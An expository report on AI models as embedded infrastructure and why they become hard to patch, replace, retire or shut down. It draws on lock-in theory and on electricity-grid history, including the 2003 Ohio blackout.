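# AI as unseen infrastructure: what happens to oversight and to the ability to correct it

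## What it means for AI to become infrastructure, and what it takes to correct it

Companies and public bodies now buy artificial intelligence as a component. They take a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and build it into a banking app, a booking system or a utility's control room. People who rely on the product may never learn that it contains a model. In this respect the model resembles infrastructure such as a water main. It also becomes harder to correct, because fixing an error means changing, withdrawing or switching off something that many other systems use, including some unknown to the people making the change.

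### The layers of an AI service

Suppose a customer writes in their bank's app that their card has stopped working abroad. A reply arrives under the bank's name. The customer does not know which model wrote it and cannot find out.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that builds a model into its own product or process. Its developers wrote the instructions for how the model should address customers, and they know which model they requested. But a layer of software between the app and the model attaches those instructions, fetches the bank's page on foreign card use and sends everything on to the model. Developers often build this layer with the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that the layer also holds routing policies, rules that decide which model or server handles each request. A question about opening hours may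 go to a cheap model and the question about the card to a more expensive one. The bank can tell which model answered only if someone kept a log.

The provider, the organisation that trains or hosts the model, is behind the router. Often an AI company trains the model and a separate cloud company runs it. The AI company knows exactly which versions exist and how they did in tests, while the cloud company knows which one it was running at that minute. Neither is likely to know what the bank does with the answer.

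Even developers who know a model's name may not know which version they are using. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that a generic name such as "gpt-4" points to the latest version, while a dated name pins one version. The thread adds that OpenAI moves the pointer only after a delay, so a developer cannot tell the version from the generic name. Intermediaries add to the uncertainty. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a developer on the forum of Replit, a service for building software, asked whether Replit calls a pinned version or the generic name, because the generic name might stop working.

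The records are scattered in the same way. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in such systems, places the evaluation reports with the model provider, and the application logs and the trail of retrieved documents with the application developer. Users hold the records of their own complaints. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can generally see and control only the part it manages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also concludes, from a legal perspective, that users best understand what they use the system for but may not know about limitations found further up the chain. The gaps are smaller where one company fills several roles, which Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, find is common. A cloud company that trains its own model and sells its own application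 can at least compare its own logs.

"AI infrastructure" also often refers to the buildings and machines on which AI runs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term for data centres, power, cooling and optical networks, with single sites that draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. The two meanings are easily confused. In August 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, and its definition of the sector covers models, data centres and hardware, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The difference matters for correction because a power failure at a data centre stops the model, so everybody notices and engineers restore the supply, whereas a fault in the model itself recurs in every data centre that runs a copy, and new servers don't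 fix it.

### The properties of infrastructure

The most cited account of infrastructure in the sense that concerns the bank is Star and Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996). They spent about three years observing and interviewing more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories while the Worm Community System was being built. The system was a shared digital library for some 1,400 researchers who studied a tiny worm. Most respondents liked it, but most had not signed on, and many turned to the early World Wide Web instead. Star and Ruhleder concluded that a system is infrastructure only in relation to what particular people do. The water supply is infrastructure for a cook making dinner, but for a plumber it is the thing being worked on. The useful question is therefore "when" something is an infrastructure.

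Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, and most of them describe the bank's model well. Infrastructure is embedded in other structures, as the model is in the chat window and the chat window is in the app. It is transparent, in that nobody has to reinvent or assemble it for each task; a developer can call the model with a few lines of code. Its reach extends beyond a single event or site, and one model version can serve banks, schools and insurers at the same time. It grows on an installed base, the equipment, software, habits and skills already in place. Their example is optical fibre laid along old railway lines. AI models similarly arrived through cloud companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) reports that nearly all AI deployments depend on firms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Infrastructure is also linked with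 conventions of practice, so it both shapes people's habits and is shaped by them. Computers kept the QWERTY layout, for example, because typists were trained on it. Similarly, a bank that spends months tuning its written instructions to one model's quirks may find that they suit no other model.

Two properties fit language models more loosely. Star and Ruhleder say that people learn infrastructure as part of membership in a group, so insiders take it for granted and newcomers must study it. A language model accepts ordinary sentences, so the bank's customer has little to study, though the bank's staff still have to learn which answers need checking. The second property, embodiment of standards, means that infrastructure plugs into other systems in a standardised way. Request formats for language models are similar enough for software to switch between models, but a developer who replaces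 one model with another gets different text in response to the same request.

The eighth property is that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down, for example when a server fails or a bridge washes out. This is only partly true of a language model. An outage puts an error message in the chat window. But if the model politely and wrongly tells the customer that the card should work, the failure is silent, because no alarm sounds and nobody has a reason to act. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), an earlier attempt to apply the eight properties to AI, proposes to study AI's hidden influence on thinking through moments of breakdown. That method would catch outages but not silent failures.

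The media scholar Hesmondhalgh (2022), in *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research*, calls several of the list's entries banal because they would still hold if "organization" or "culture" replaced "infrastructure". He adds that dams, pylons and bridges are in plain view, and that the cook and the plumber surely both know that a water system exists. The charge of vagueness is fair, since the list describes infrastructure without distinguishing it from everything else. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, offers something closer to a test, under which a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their practices around it, when taking part requires access to it, and when replacing it causes serious disruption. A model that suggests captions in a photo app fails that test, however well hidden it is, but the bank's model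 passes if the bank has closed the telephone desk that used to handle such questions.

Star and Ruhleder already acknowledged that the visibility of infrastructure depends on who is using or maintaining it. Their plumber looks directly at the pipes, and they note that the internet does not work for a blind person who lacks a Braille terminal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarizes Star's later view that infrastructure is invisible to the people it serves well and visible when it breaks down or excludes people. An AI model is visible to the provider's engineers, who look at it all day, and in a different way to a customer whose messages it keeps misreading. Correction is difficult because the customer cannot change the model and the engineers who can do not see the fault.

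### The corrective actions

A correction is any change to a deployed model intended to fix a fault. The table orders six corrections by how much of the existing service each removes. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model produces. A dependent is any person, program or organisation that can no longer work properly if the model changes or goes away, and a fallback is whatever the dependent uses instead.

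| Action | What it does | Who can carry it out | What they must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Adds a filter, rewrites instructions or limits a feature; leaves the weights alone | The deployer for its own product, the provider for everyone | What the bad output looks like, well enough to catch it |
| Retrain | Alters the weights through further training | The provider, or a deployer that holds the weights or has permission to adjust them | What causes the fault, and what else the new training will disturb |
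| Roll back | Returns the service to an earlier version | The provider, or a deployer while the earlier version remains on offer | When the fault appeared, and that the earlier version lacks it |
| Replace | Puts a different model in the same place | The deployer, or whoever controls the router or the generic name | How the substitute performs on the deployer's own tasks |
| Retire | Withdraws a model permanently, usually after a notice period; later requests fail | The provider | Who still depends on the model, and whether they can move in time |
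| Shut down | Stops the model at once, with or without a successor | The provider or cloud host; the deployer within its own product | Whether stopping does less harm than running, and which dependents have a fallback |

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for companies that serve advanced models over the internet, divides the scale more finely. A provider can start by limiting access, either by blocking some users or by capping the number of requests. It can then restrict features or forbid high-stakes uses. Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, barring its return until an independent review approves it, or destroying the system. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a company throttles a misused model for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services, so the list has to exist before the emergency. *Deployment Corrections* acknowledges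 that providers have more trouble identifying the users of downstream applications, such as the bank's customer, than their paying clients. Any of these users may be an unrecorded dependent, one that the provider or operator does not know about.

Finding the cause of a failure can be as hard as finding everything that depends on the AI. Neumann and Singh describe a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a matching reply, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. Because the language model was responding to what the earlier steps gave it, retraining it would not fix the fault. Retraining can also fall short when the model itself is at fault. *Deployment Corrections*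 notes that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous output without directly removing the capability behind it.

### Hosted models and open weights

How far a correction reaches depends on where the model's weights are stored. A hosted model stays on machines that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and customers send it text and get text back. If the provider loads different weights under the same name, the next request goes to the new model, and nobody downstream has to install anything. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT this way on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Three weeks later it replaced one paid service mode with another, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), existing requests for the old mode moved over automatically.

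A provider can change a hosted model for everybody in an afternoon. Few older infrastructures allow anything like this, and the ninth property Star later added to the list is that people fix infrastructure in modular increments, never all at once from above. Changing the model for everybody at once helps with correction, but it also means that a change for the worse reaches everybody. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a new version may do worse on some tasks even when most measures improve, and gave this as the reason for letting developers pin a version. Pinning protects the bank from an unwelcome change, but if the pinned version has a fault, the bank keeps that fault even after the provider has fixed it in a newer version.

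Open weights are those a developer publishes for anyone to download. Each download is a complete copy that runs on the holder's own machines without further contact with the developer. The developer can publish a repaired version or delete the original from its website, but cannot alter or switch off the copies. To correct them all, every holder has to learn of the fault and decide to act. The same problem arises in a second scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, where the weights of one company's model leak and outsiders use the copy to attack another company's hosted model. The hosted model is the only one that anybody can withdraw, even though it was the one attacked.

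The same independence can benefit a deployer. A bank that runs its own copy of a model knows exactly which version answered, and no provider can retire that copy. Some open models can still be controlled centrally, because many deployers use them through a cloud host, which can remove its copy for all of them at once. Openness also helps oversight only to a limited extent. Neumann and Singh point out that an auditor can inspect an open model's weights and still see nothing of the filters, routers and databases around it.

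### How far AI has entered critical infrastructure

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is becoming essential to running the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. They think the stakes are higher now than in the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. A model that fails at a bank may send a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may cut off power or water.

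Solid numbers on AI adoption are scarcer than the trend would suggest. Cen and colleagues searched more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found about 9,700 organisations with some link to the AI industry, or 4,520 after they dropped those that seldom appeared. These counts indicate the size of the network, but not the adoption rate or how many power companies would be affected if a given model suddenly became unavailable. They include investors, chip makers and regulators, their coverage is densest around the large model providers, and they miss private contracts.

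Pendleton and colleagues' central argument is that their remedies should be in place now, because delay could make it "prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems". They expect AI gradually to displace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. *Deployment Corrections* made a similar forecast three years earlier: withdrawal gets harder as more users adopt a model and as they put it to more sensitive uses. Its evidence was the withdrawal of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Those cases show that a model is easy to remove when almost nobody relies on it, but they cannot show how quickly removal gets harder after that.

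The forecast also covers two kinds of reversal. Returning to an earlier model version can be quick, at least for a hosted model whose older version still runs. Returning to the arrangement that preceded AI is harder, because it requires people who remember the work, equipment that still functions and a budget for both. A utility that has dismissed its night-shift controllers, for example, cannot restore them by rolling back the model. Pendleton and colleagues' warning is strongest for this second kind, where the obstacle is what the organisation has given up rather than the model itself.

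## Theories of why embedded technology becomes hard to change

To explain why people keep using a technology they would not choose today, economists point to the benefits users gain when others use the same technology, historians to the organisations that grow up around it, and software engineers to undocumented connections. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, added that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they are clear, changing it has become difficult. These explanations lead to different remedies, so anyone who wants to correct a widely used AI model needs to know which of them applies.

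### Increasing returns and path dependence

A technology has increasing returns if each user gets more out of it as the number of users grows. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it. An early lead can then attract more users and grow, even if it came about by luck. Economists call such a process path-dependent because its outcome depends on the order of past events as well as the merits of the options.

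The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of a technology that became hard to change. According to David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the printer Christopher Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys of his machine because its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. The United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs that did not jam came with a more sensible keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, when the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

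David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Employers wanted the keyboard that typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the one that employers owned, so each QWERTY machine sold and each typist trained on it gave others more reason to choose QWERTY. Manufacturers conformed to QWERTY because they could change a layout at little cost, while typists could not cheaply retrain. David cites US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Few private employers had reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

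What the market settled on was a layout, and no single manufacturer owned the result. Remington's competitors sold QWERTY machines too.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, supplied the mathematics, which he published in revised form as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B for good. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Someone who prefers B gets a + s·n(A) from choosing A and b + s·n(B) from choosing B, where b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of existing users, and s is the gain from each of them. This person chooses A, against their own taste, once

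n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / s.

If b exceeds a by 4 and each user adds 0.1, every newcomer chooses A once A leads by more than 40 users, and the lead then only grows. B has a similar threshold. Until the lead crosses one of these thresholds, it rises and falls at random. It is certain to cross one eventually, but even an observer who knows everyone's preferences cannot predict which. Under diminishing returns, by contrast, the two technologies end up sharing the market.

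The result holds only if extra users keep bringing gains. Arthur points out that if those gains level off, both technologies may survive. He also thought the most common case in practice was simpler than his model. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and machinery have adapted to that technology. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. An AI model would fit that description if a bank built its app around it when it was the best available.

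### A worked example with 100 firms

The people in Arthur's model never switch technologies, but correcting a technology often requires existing users to switch. Suppose 100 firms all use system A. Each gets a yearly benefit of 10 from the system itself and another 0.1 for every firm that uses it, so each gets 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. System B offers 14 plus 0.1 per user. If every firm switched to B, each would get 24. But a firm that switches alone gets 14 + 0.1 × 1 = 14.1, which is less than the 20 it gets from A, so no firm switches.

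The table shows the choice facing the next firm as more of the others leave.

| Firms already on B | Next firm stays on A | Next firm moves to B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 14.1 | Stay |
| 10 | 19.0 | 15.1 | Stay |
| 29 | 17.1 | 17.0 | Stay |
| 30 | 17.0 | 17.1 | Move |
| 60 | 14.0 | 20.1 | Move |
| 99 | 10.1 | 24.0 | Move |

A firm benefits from leaving system A once 30 others have left, and after that the rest follow without encouragement. Each departure also makes A worth 0.1 less to every firm still using it.

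A government that offered 5 to each firm that moved would change nothing, since 14.1 + 5 is less than 20. An offer of 6 would start firms moving, and eventually all of them would leave A. Arthur warns that policy faces the same difficulty, in that small subsidies do not revive the losing technology and large ones drive out the winner. If enough firms agreed to move together, they would not need a subsidy. Any 61 firms that did so would get 20.1 each, more than they would get by staying, even if nobody joined them.

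Now suppose A and B share one interface, so that a user of either counts as a user of both. Every firm gets 0.1 × 100 = 10 from the common pool, whichever system it picks. A is then worth 20 to each firm and B is worth 24, no matter how many other firms have switched. The lock-in disappears because no firm has to wait for another before moving to B.

Even with a shared interface, switching has a cost. If a firm must spend 2 on retraining and testing, the extra 4 a year from B repays it in six months. If it must spend 40, repayment takes ten years, and a firm that expects to replace B before then will not switch. The web notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* give the general rule that unless the discounted gain from the new technology exceeds the switching cost, not switching is an equilibrium. Nobody gains by changing alone, even though another outcome would be better for all.

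### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard story and the theory built on it in a series of articles. They considered the Navy experiments unreliable and pointed to a 1956 test for the US government that found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) contrasts their articles with David's account.

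Liebowitz and Margolis also object on theoretical grounds that an early choice is not a market failure if it persists without doing harm, or if it turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. They reserve the term for cases in which people stay with a worse option even though they know of a better one and switching would be worthwhile. They argue that such cases depend on restrictive assumptions that real markets usually overcome.

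In the example of the 100 firms, if system B has an owner, the owner can pay the first 30 firms to move. Covering each firm's loss for the year, measured when it moves, costs 90 in total. Once all 100 firms are on B, they gain 400 a year between them, and the owner can charge them for some of that gain. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody can price or promote a technology. AI models do have owners, who can offer discounts to new customers, so on this point the AI market looks more like the one Liebowitz and Margolis describe.

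Laboratory evidence also favours them. In experiments published in 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, quotes their conclusion that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. However, the keyboard story depends on years of trained habit, which a laboratory cannot easily reproduce.

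David had conceded in 1985 that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". Arthur gave a stronger reply. He observed that a technology improves with use, so the loser of an early contest stops improving. He thought petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and he cited later engineering work suggesting that a fully developed steam car might have been preferable. That car was never built, so it can't be compared with petrol cars. Harmful lock-in may therefore be more common than the proven cases suggest, but the theory is hard to refute for the same reason.

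Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether users missed a better product that was worth the cost of switching. The dispute leaves out an important part of correcting AI, because a bank whose model gives wrong answers has a problem even if every rival model is just as bad. Liebowitz and Margolis would accept a high switching cost as a sound reason to stay, but that cost also keeps the faulty model running.

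### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, based a different explanation on the history of electric power and believed that it applied more widely. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes his view that historians can study all large-scale technology as a history of systems, which in his work include firms and people as well as machines. He wrote in 1987 that such systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", in a passage excerpted in the reading notes of Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*. The mass behind this momentum comes above all from the organisations and people with an interest in keeping the systems going.

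Momentum has a direction, so it obstructs some changes much more than others. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes said that many of the inventors at General Motors made minor adjustments to a technology that tended to hold its course. Large companies welcome such inventions and often reject those that would change their direction. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) describes how Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass, rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital. Sperry often had to set up a new company to make a new device.

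In the economists' example, all 100 firms would be better off on system B, so their only difficulty is coordinating the switch. The momentum account differs because some people lose from the change, such as the engineer whose expertise becomes worthless or the supplier whose contract ends. They have reason to resist even a well-coordinated move, and a shared interface would not remove that reason.

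Momentum can also destroy the alternatives to a technology. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept, describes how Americans adopted the private car, built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport. The dense cities that buses and trolleys served well no longer exist, so returning to public transport is impractical. The utility that has dismissed its night-shift controllers is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

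Hughes did not think any of this was inevitable. He told *American Heritage* that technology is tamable, and cited the local councils that delayed electrification in Victorian England for years. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting later extended his account past the stage of momentum. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, they argue that mature systems go on to the three phases named in the title.

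### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) links the difficulty of changing a technology to when people learn of its harms. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else has adapted to the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended keeping other options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse cheaply, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem.

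Much advice on AI deals with only half of the dilemma. It favours acting early, when change is easier, but does not address how poor the information is at that stage. Herrera wants governance to correct problems before they become embedded in organisational routines and market structures. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) want developers to assess systemic risks before they release a model. They list path dependence among the mechanisms that make those risks worse, but they also acknowledge that the risks are emergent and that any quantification is uncertain.

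The dilemma still applies to hosted AI models, even though each new version lets the provider start again. Customers build their processes around having a model at all, and those processes outlast any single version. Silent failures make the timing worse, because dependence keeps growing while nobody knows about the harm, and the period when change is easy may end before anyone complains.

### Hidden dependencies in machine learning

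The theories so far assume that people know what depends on what. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and fellow Google engineers questioned that assumption in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Programmers call shortcuts that save time now but add maintenance work later "technical debt". The engineers argue that machine learning accumulates this debt in ways that ordinary software does not.

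"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" lists undeclared consumers as one reason these systems become hard to change. For example, one team writes its model's predictions to a log, and another team, short of time, feeds the log into its own system without telling anyone. When the first team changes its model, even for the better, it may break a system it didn't know was using the predictions.

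Another reason is entanglement. A model weighs all its inputs together, so changing one may change the importance of all the others. The same holds for training settings and the selection of data. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Entanglement makes a fault hard to fix in isolation, because the repair also changes behaviour that was correct.

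The two problems occur together when one system adapts to another's errors. Suppose the bank's model marks too many customer messages as urgent, and the bank's developers add a rule that ignores a third of the marks. If the provider fixes the model, the rule starts to discard real emergencies. Sculley and colleagues describe longer chains, in which a second model is trained to correct the first for a slightly different task, and a third corrects the second. These chains can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse.

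Older technology had entanglements too. Hughes recounts that iron hulls and electric motors created magnetic fields that disturbed ships' compasses, and that the errors mattered more as guns gained range. But a ship's officers could see the compass go wrong. Software tools can trace which pieces of code use which others, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common. They reported engineering experience and did not measure how often these problems occur.

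They recommend restricting access to a model's output so that its consumers have to declare themselves. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input, which protects whatever uses it from changes but means maintaining several versions, some of them out of date. Their third remedy is to put a common interface around bought-in components. Otherwise the code that connects a component to everything else, which may make up 95 percent of a mature system, tends to tie the system to that component's peculiarities.

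These remedies were easier to apply at Google than they are for a language model sold to the public, because a company can search its own systems for undeclared consumers but not the systems of its customers or its customers' customers.

### Whether AI models are interchangeable

The case for expecting lock-in starts with what a deployer invests in one model. The bank tunes the model's instructions, trains its staff, collects examples to adjust the model and connects it to its own records. Its risk department approves the model after weeks of testing. If the bank switched to a different model, it might have to redo some of this work. Economists have long argued that investments specific to one supplier leave the buyer open to pressure from that supplier. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) applies this theory to business software. Klotz expects software vendors to raise switching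 costs further by using AI to personalise their products and build them into customers' workflows. Firms that write their own software with AI coding agents avoid some of this, but in his analysis they own the code and still depend on somebody else's AI.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues the opposite, that models are becoming commodities and that training a large one gives its maker no lasting advantage. The training data comes mostly from the public internet, and the main methods for cutting costs are published. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that matched a leading OpenAI model in reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. He concludes that the firms that build applications will displace the model companies, because they can buy models from anyone.

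Grogan wrote in March 2026 that openly available models had matched the best commercial ones. By December the best open models were some months behind again. His argument can still hold for much everyday work, since a bank that answers questions about blocked cards may not need the strongest model. It is less convincing where a deployer needs the strongest model or where small differences in behaviour matter. Grogan himself says that any remaining data advantage lies in the adjustments and operating records that build up through particular deployments, and these are the hardest things for a deployer to move.

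The example of the 100 firms helps separate the two claims. With a language model, the extra 0.1 per user would represent the tools other people build for it, the published advice on how to instruct it, and the supply of staff who know it. Similar request formats let users of different models share much of this, so firms have little reason to wait for one another, which supports the commodity view. But each firm still has its own cost of moving, and a common format reduces only part of it. The bank can send the same question to a new model, but it still has to check whether the new answers are right. Coding agents may make the connecting code cheaper to rewrite, but the new model would still need testing and approval.

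Typewriter makers competed hard, but the QWERTY layout stayed. AI providers may likewise compete hard while request formats, working habits and reliance on AI remain the same. A bank could then easily replace a faulty model, but this would not help it return to how it worked before AI.

### What the theories predict

The later evidence on power grids, telephone networks and AI withdrawals can count for or against each of these theories only if its predictions are stated beforehand. The table shows what each theory implies for AI.

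| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Deployers stay with a model that they would all gain by leaving, then move in a rush once enough others have gone or a shared interface arrives | Deployers leave one at a time, whenever something better appears |
| Technological momentum | Organisations accept patches and new versions readily but resist removing AI from a process, most of all where jobs and contracts depend on it | Organisations remove AI about as readily as they update it |
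| Collingridge's dilemma | Correction costs more the longer a system has been in use, and evidence of serious harm arrives after the cost has risen | Serious harm comes to light while withdrawal is still cheap, or old systems prove as easy to withdraw as new ones |
| Hidden dependencies | Even improvements break things that the provider did not know about, and less often where it restricts and records access | Changes cause trouble only for dependents the provider had on its list |
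| Interchangeable models | Deployers replace a model within the notice period, with little rewriting or retesting | Replacement takes months, or deployers keep a worse model to avoid it |

Several of these predictions could be true at once, and a slow withdrawal is by itself consistent with nearly all of them. Cases where a shared interface already exists and deployers still do not switch are more informative, because waiting for other firms cannot explain the delay. If the time goes into rewriting and testing, each deployer's own switching costs are the likelier cause, and better tools could shorten the delay. If the replacement is ready and people inside the organisation still oppose it, momentum explains more. If everyone agrees to the change and something unexpected still breaks, the first problem was the lack of a list of what depended on the old system.

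## Evidence from electricity grids

A power grid must match generation to demand from second to second, and its operators cannot switch it off for repairs without cutting off everyone who uses it. Engineers have nevertheless replaced whole supply systems, traced failures that nobody noticed at the time, and restarted grids after complete blackouts. The records of these episodes include durations and costs, which the theories of lock-in lack, but they mainly cover completed changes and failures large enough to investigate.

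### Replacing direct current in New York

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in Manhattan began supplying 59 customers in 1882, according to HeraldNet's *New York finally pulls plug on DC electricity* (2007). Two years later it had 508 customers and more than 10,000 lamps, according to NYISO, which runs New York State's grid. The station produced direct current, which flows one way only. Most of the world switched to alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, because transformers let it travel long distances. Electricity Forum's *NYC pulls plug on DC service* reports that the utility, Consolidated Edison, froze development of its direct-current network in 1928 but kept supplying the major customers already on it. It cut the last cable on 14 November 2007.

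The phase-out therefore ended 79 years after the owner stopped investing in the old direct-current system. Increasing returns do not explain the delay well. A building with direct-current motors did not need to wait for its neighbours to switch, since alternating current was already available in the city. The cost of replacing its own equipment held it back, and Consolidated Edison set no early deadline that would have forced the expense.

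Running both systems also caused problems. Edison Tech Center's *New York City Historic Power Plants* describes apartments where the alternating-current and direct-current outlets looked the same, and many people burned out appliances by using the wrong one. According to a newspaper report quoted on the blog Isegoria, the utility moved thousands of direct-current users to alternating current in the last several years of direct-current service. Some kept their old machinery and installed converters to turn alternating current back into direct current on site, so the utility could retire the direct-current supply without waiting for every old motor to wear out.

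### Changing the frequency of a grid

Alternating current also has a frequency, measured in hertz, or cycles per second. Many motors and mains clocks run at a speed set by it. On a 60-hertz supply, a clock built for 50 hertz gains 12 minutes every hour, and a motor built for 25 hertz is driven toward 2.4 times its intended speed. A utility that changes the frequency must therefore alter or replace equipment inside its customers' homes and factories. It must also convert everyone on the same circuit together, because no household can choose its own frequency.

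Los Angeles finished converting its grid from 50 to 60 hertz in 1948. According to secondary accounts, this cost $34 million for 765,000 customers, or about $44 each. Ontario began a larger conversion, from 25 to 60 hertz, the following year. *Ontario Hydro*, a history of the provincial utility, puts the cost at $352 million and credits the utility's chairman, Robert Saunders, with pushing the programme through. Both conversions resemble the joint move in the example of the 100 firms. In each case, one organisation supplied all the customers and could set a date for each district, so customers did not have to find one another and agree.

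Even so, Ontario did not convert everyone. The Northern Miner's *Ontario Hydro plans 60-cycle conversion* describes a later plan to deal with customers who still used 25-hertz power. The plan allowed five years for the customers' equipment, followed by the utility's own facilities, at a total cost of up to $200 million. The utility expected to gain 20 megawatts of generating capacity and cut peak demand by 21 megawatts. Waiting had made the change easier to justify, since most of the customers' equipment was by then more than 50 years old and would soon have needed replacing anyway.

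Japan never unified its two grid frequencies. The east of the country uses 50 hertz and the west 60, a division that dates from German and American generators bought in the 1890s. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out Fukushima Daiichi and other power stations in the east. The converters between the two halves could carry only about one gigawatt, so the west could send little help, and Tokyo's utility resorted to rolling blackouts. A single frequency would have allowed larger transfers, but it is impossible to say how many blackouts it would have prevented, because the west's spare generation and power lines were also limited.

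### The Ohio control room on 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the US cost. It traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio whose operators relied on alarms to flag which of their many readings needed attention. The table gives a timeline of the alarm failure in local time.

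| Time | What happened | What reached the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program stalls soon afterwards | No warning that the alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | A line shared with the neighbouring utility AEP disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; AEP phones at 14:32, and the operators reply that they saw nothing |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and its programs move to a backup | Nothing; an automatic page goes to the computer staff |
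| 14:54 | The backup fails too | Some screens take up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of one to three |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server, and its diagnostics look normal | Still no alarms, and the staff do not ask the operators to check |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm, though callers soon report voltage spikes and a "bump" |
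| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP disconnects for good | A minute later an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | An overloaded line disconnects, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio | The operators can no longer contain it |

The alarm program stalled while processing a single event, and new readings piled up behind it until they overflowed the program's memory buffers. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings, so the operators could have checked the grid by hand if they had known the alarms had failed. Software can alert operators when an alarm system fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such function, so nothing prompted anyone to check, as with the bank's chatbot that answers politely and wrongly.

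The backup server did not help because it inherited the fault. When the main server failed, the control system moved the alarm program, still stalled, to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems thought to be independent. The restart at 15:08 gave false reassurance because the diagnostics confirmed only that the alarm program was running, not that it was producing alarms.

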